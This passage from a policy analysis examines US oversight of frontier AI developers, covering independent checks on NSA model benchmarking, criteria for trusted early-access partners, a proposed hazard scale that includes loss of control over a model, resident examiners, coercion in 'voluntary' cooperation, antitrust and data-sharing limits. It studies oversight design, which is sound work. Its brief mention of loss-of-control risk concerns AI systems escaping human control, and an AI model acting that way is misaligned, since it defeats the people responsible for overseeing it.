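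Liu slightly overstates the director's formal power, because the Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark. But the Treasury knows little about offensive hacking and CISA is short of staff, so neither is likely to overrule the NSA on a technical question.

Under Liu's proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) to assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, in which outside assessors check a service before an agency authorises its use. Liu suggests four centres, none of which depends on developers for money: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute.

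But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses should not have this job, because its sponsor is the NSA. The other three are more distant from the NSA, but their sponsors are in the same department. The cap on staff time at defence centres could also leave them too few people for the extra work.

An Energy Department laboratory or the cybersecurity centre that MITRE runs for NIST would be more independent of the NSA. Either could repeat the NSA's assessments using the same secret tests and report disagreements to both the NSA and the intelligence committees. The NSA probably assesses so few models each year that a second team could check every decision.

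Private evaluators are another option. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection by Rosen and O'Brien, Theo Bearman of the think tank IAPS notes that the benchmarking process has no apparent role for them and doubts that government testers alone can keep up with new models. The *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill, would make the largest developers hire licensed "independent verification organisations" to assess how well those developers control catastrophic risks, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. These organisations would be independent of the NSA but would rely on developers for business, so the licensing official would have to make sure they couldn't win it by being lenient.

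This kind of check would also help outsiders judge the developers, whose claims about safety and security they currently have no reliable way to verify (Brundage, 2026). The September accord provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Criteria for trusted partners

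Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners that get a covered model before its general release. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. There are currently no public criteria, so neither the partners nor the organisations left out can tell how the developer and the government chose.

Criteria based on function are fairer than a list of approved names. For example, they could require that a partner:

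- runs an essential service, or maintains software that many essential services use
- has staff who can check the flaws that the model finds and repair them
- can keep the model away from unauthorised users
- agrees to report flaws in other organisations' software to its makers
- does not use early access for product development or marketing

The requirement for skilled staff would exclude many of the organisations that most need protection. Jam Kraprayoon, also of IAPS, points out that hospitals often have small budgets and security teams, so giving them a powerful model would not be enough. A national laboratory or university could become a trusted partner on behalf of a group of hospitals or water utilities, run the model on the software they have in common, and give them tested repairs. Kraprayoon's colleague Christopher Covino sees a similar role for the national laboratories in testing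 defensive AI for infrastructure operators.

A programme could publish its criteria but keep its partners' names private, since naming them might attract attackers. But an organisation that is turned down should learn which criterion it failed and be able to ask a different official to review the decision. Otherwise publishing the criteria would do little to prevent favouritism.

### A hazard scale and resident examiners

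*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would go much further than Liu's plan. The November proposal, on the Washington Sun's website, lists no author, so readers can't tell whether its writers have a stake in the outcome. It would replace the single classified threshold with a published scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards. NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. They would base it on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle germs.

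The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, an important improvement on the order's threshold, which covers only cyber capabilities. A developer would also know in advance what safeguards it needed at each level. But an AI model is harder to classify than a germ, because a new tool or a better prompt can give an old model new abilities, so the agencies would have to reassess models after their release. Six months also seems optimistic for agreeing on the first version of the scale.

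Under one proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, much as bank examiners do at large banks. They would have full access to the facilities and models and could check the safeguards during development. They would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions. That boundary would be hard to maintain, since delaying a release for security reasons is also a business decision.

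Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account, describes in more detail how a similar system could work. In it, a resident team of 10 to 12 examiners monitors the company's conduct, while a separate team from a national laboratory tests its models. The company gives 45 days' notice before its own staff start using a new model. The laboratory team then has 30 days to test a version without the usual safeguards in a government-controlled environment.

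Separating the two teams is sensible because resident examiners may grow sympathetic to people they see every day. The laboratory team visits all the developers, so it can also compare them. But the system would be expensive. In the scenario, the company is the twelfth to come under the rules, which implies 120 to 144 resident examiners. If each cost $250,000 a year, the annual bill would be $30 million to $36 million, at least three times CAISI's reported budget, excluding laboratory tests.

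Banking also shows that examiners can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its examiners, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The examiners had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. AI examiners would need deadlines for fixing problems and the power to enforce them.

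| Proposal | Who does the checking | Whom they depend on | What they might be reluctant to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's plan | Defence FFRDCs | The Defense Department | Mistakes by the NSA |
| *FRONTIER Act* | Licensed private organisations | The developers that hire them | Problems that could lose them a client |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Federal examiners inside companies | The government | The government's own failures |
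| *The Frontier Scenario* | Resident examiners and a national laboratory | The government | The government's own failures |

Each of these checkers depends on someone, so it makes sense to combine two that depend on different people, such as a national laboratory for the classified tests and a private auditor for the company's ordinary security.

### How voluntary the cooperation is

A developer that works with the government on security may also be selling to it or in a legal dispute with it. Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 covers only "willing" companies, but the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that contracts should prevent any company from disabling or materially changing an AI system the national security agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate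 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

Refusing a security partnership is not obviously a reason to lose a contract under this clause. A company's lawyers could still worry, because officials decide what counts as a pattern of conduct. Crowell & Moring similarly ask whether taking part in the memorandum's planned reserve of private AI experts, who would help the government when needed, will become an informal condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

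The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how serious such a dispute can become. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the court rulings that followed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law.

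The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. A military user has good reason to fear that a supplier could switch off a model during an operation, but developers also need to change their models to repair weaknesses and block new jailbreaks. An agreement should therefore specify who can approve an update to a government copy and how quickly, so that the developer's ability to repair the model doesn't later become evidence against the developer.

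Supporters of the voluntary approach can rightly reply that companies have kept cooperating despite these disputes and that the government is entitled to choose its suppliers, but neither point shows that a company is free to refuse. Developers might cooperate because they value the help or because they fear the consequences of refusing, and an outsider couldn't tell which from the signed agreement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* contends that the administration regularly prevents releases on unspecified criteria, which, if true, would make refusing risky for any developer.

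The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. Congress could close those gaps with a narrow law requiring developers to submit certain models for testing, with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Although compulsory, this could be less coercive in practice than a voluntary request from an agency that can punish a company in some unrelated way for refusing.

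An agency can make its programme more voluntary by keeping it separate from procurement. The agreement could bar officials from considering a developer's refusal, or any weaknesses it discloses, when they make decisions about contracts. It could also let the developer leave without giving a reason. Outsiders should look for at least one developer that has refused or left and kept its government business. If there is no such case, the programme may simply be popular, but outsiders can't yet tell whether a developer could refuse or leave without losing that business.

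### Who gains from early access

Early access lets trusted partners repair their systems before criminals get the same model. OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 12 days before the administration cleared a broad release. A bank among them could use that time to find and fix flaws, while a smaller rival had to wait. Hickok worries that the administration can use such powers to pick winners and losers.

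Some inequality is unavoidable, because giving everyone early access would amount to a public release. The inequality is easier to defend if the partners' work also protects organisations that were not chosen. A partner that fixes a widely used software library helps everyone who installs the update, whereas a bank that fixes its own software mainly helps itself. The government should favour partners whose fixes other organisations can use, and require all partners to share what they find through coordinated disclosure.

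Developers also gain and lose. David Sacks said the 30-day limit let companies follow the framework without delaying releases, because they could make other preparations during that time. He also said the framework should apply only to models with a major advance in cyber capabilities, not to each new version, as reported in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). This would spare small developers most of the burden, since few of them build such models. But large developers that regularly meet the NSA may get better warnings and more influence over the rules. A programme can reduce that advantage by giving smaller companies the same unclassified warnings on the same day.

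Rival developers that cooperate on safety may face antitrust claims. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

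The suit has an obvious difficulty, because several executives can express the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. It also concerns the pace of development rather than sharing the addresses of an attacker's servers, though a security meeting could drift from one subject to the other. Suppose two developers learn that their next models can both break into a common banking system. Telling each other about the weakness is security cooperation, but privately promising to delay both releases by three months could look like a cartel to customers who wanted the new models.

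The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act's antitrust exemption covers the exchange of threat information, so it probably wouldn't protect that promise. An agency can avoid the problem by discussing release dates with each developer separately and limiting joint meetings to attackers, flaws and defences. Official guidance with worked examples would also help. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

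### Limits on the use of shared data

A security programme can work with very little personal data, as Anthropic and the NNSA showed when they tested the nuclear filter on invented conversations. The privacy risk grows when a developer reports what particular customers asked, or when an agency keeps the data for other purposes.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticises NSPM-11 for replacing Biden's detailed protections with general promises. Biden's framework prohibited some government uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of American "citizens", although the Constitution protects noncitizens too. This wording matters to AI companies because many of their researchers are immigrants.

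NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance, but it doesn't specify how long they may keep a developer's customer records. Agencies have to look at other laws for that. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act restricts how agencies use threat information, but its exceptions let prosecutors use it in cases of espionage, identity theft or trade secret theft.

The Act also lets a company leave in personal information that is directly related to a threat. This is sensible when the customer is an attacker, but a developer that mistakes a start-up for a distiller could also pass the owner's name to the government, and the owner might never find out. A separate law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts when some online services can voluntarily give the government the contents of customers' messages. It has an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious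 injury. It is less clear how far the law covers conversations with a chatbot, because Congress passed it in 1986.

An agreement can be stricter than these laws. It could let the agency use customer data only for the threat that prompted the report, and require a court order for any other use. It could also require the agency to delete the data after a fixed period unless an investigation is open, and to tell everyone who received a mistaken report that it was wrong. Investigators may object that the limit on use could make them ignore evidence of an unrelated serious crime. An exception for threats to life would address most of that objection without turning a security programme into a general source of tips.

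An inspector general, who audits an agency from within, can usually read files that outsiders can't. Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, inspectors general must report to Congress every two years on how agencies handle the information they receive. A programme that shares data outside the Act should have a similar audit.

### A checklist of measures

These five measures would give an outsider a reasonable picture of whether a programme works:

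| Measure | How to count it | Does any programme publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to warning | Days between an agency learning of a threat and the developer hearing about it | None known |
| Share of warnings acted on | Warnings that led to a search, a block or a repair, as a share of all warnings sent | None known |
| Findings fixed before release | Serious weaknesses that the developer repaired and the testers rechecked, as a share of those they found | None known |
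| Audits done | Completed outside audits of the programme, with the number of recommendations carried out | Partly: the inspectors general's reports cover sharing under the 2015 Act |
| Participation by smaller firms and universities | The number that took part and what they received | Partly: the Genesis Mission publishes its awards, but it is not a security programme |

CAISI's total number of evaluations fits none of these measures. Neither the Frontier Model Forum nor Gold Eagle has published figures on its results. Gold Eagle also hasn't explained how it chooses software to test or how long it will share findings only with participants, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*.

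Outsiders can't use publication dates to work out how much time passed between detection and warning. In the distillation case, for example, only the agencies know when they first learned of the campaigns.

Averages can hide a serious delay. If nine warnings each take three days and the tenth takes 200, the mean is almost 23 days but the median is three. An agency should publish the median and the longest delay, because the slowest warning may have been the most important.

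The share of warnings acted on depends on what counts as action. Suppose a developer receives 100 warnings. It makes changes in response to 30, searches its logs in response to 50 but finds nothing, and ignores 20. The share is 30 per cent if only changes count and 80 per cent if searches count too. The higher figure is fairer, because a careful search is a proper response even when it finds nothing. The agency should also ask why the developer ignored 20 warnings, which may have arrived too late or contained too little detail.

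Findings need sorting by severity, because otherwise a developer that fixes 45 minor weaknesses and leaves five serious ones can report that it fixed 90 per cent before release. Bearman recommends setting clear expectations for how companies must act on test results before they pass a model on. Without such expectations, testers may record a finding as closed because the developer has replied to it, even if the model hasn't changed.

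Participation figures should record what each organisation received, because a university that attended one workshop benefits less than one that tested an unreleased model. Low participation may be justified in a programme that protects the weights of three leading models, but not in one that distributes warnings.

An agency can collect some of this information before a real attack by sending developers a harmless practice warning and measuring how long each takes to read it, search its logs and reply. The Defense Department's new framework for measuring the performance of its laboratories and FFRDCs could include such exercises. The framework's announcement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, covers defence research in general, so someone would have to add the measures for AI security.
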